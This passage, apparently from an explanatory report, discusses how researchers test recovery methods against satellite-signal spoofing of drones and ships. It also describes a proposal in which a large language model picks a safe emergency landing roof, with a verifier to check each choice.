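Even the tests on real vehicles usually simulate the attack, though UnRocker's test used a loudspeaker to attack a real drone. The DeLorean team had no equipment for producing false signals, so it added false values to the sensor readings in software, and Dash and colleagues did the same. Simulation gives precise control over the attack and avoids broadcasting false satellite signals in public. But a real spoofing signal may come and go as the vehicle turns, affect several readings at once or disrupt the receiver in ways that a constant bias doesn't reproduce.

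Reported attacks involve drones as well as ships. Iran claimed that it used a cyber-attack to force an American RQ-170 surveillance drone to land, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues cite this incident as the motivation for their example. There appears to be no public account of any of these recovery methods saving a vehicle or plant from a real attack. Operators may have reasons not to publish such events, so the methods could be in use despite the lack of reports. Without such reports, the methods' failure rates in ordinary service are unknown.

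Some of the newest designs haven't reached this stage of testing. Existing methods need someone to enter safe target sets before the mission. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose having a large language model choose them during flight instead. In their example, the model receives a camera image of four buildings, two of them crowded, and picks an empty roof for an emergency landing. A conventional recovery controller then flies the drone there. The model could choose a roof that is unsafe or out of reach, so they also plan a verifier to check each choice. They leave systematic evaluation in realistic conditions to future work.
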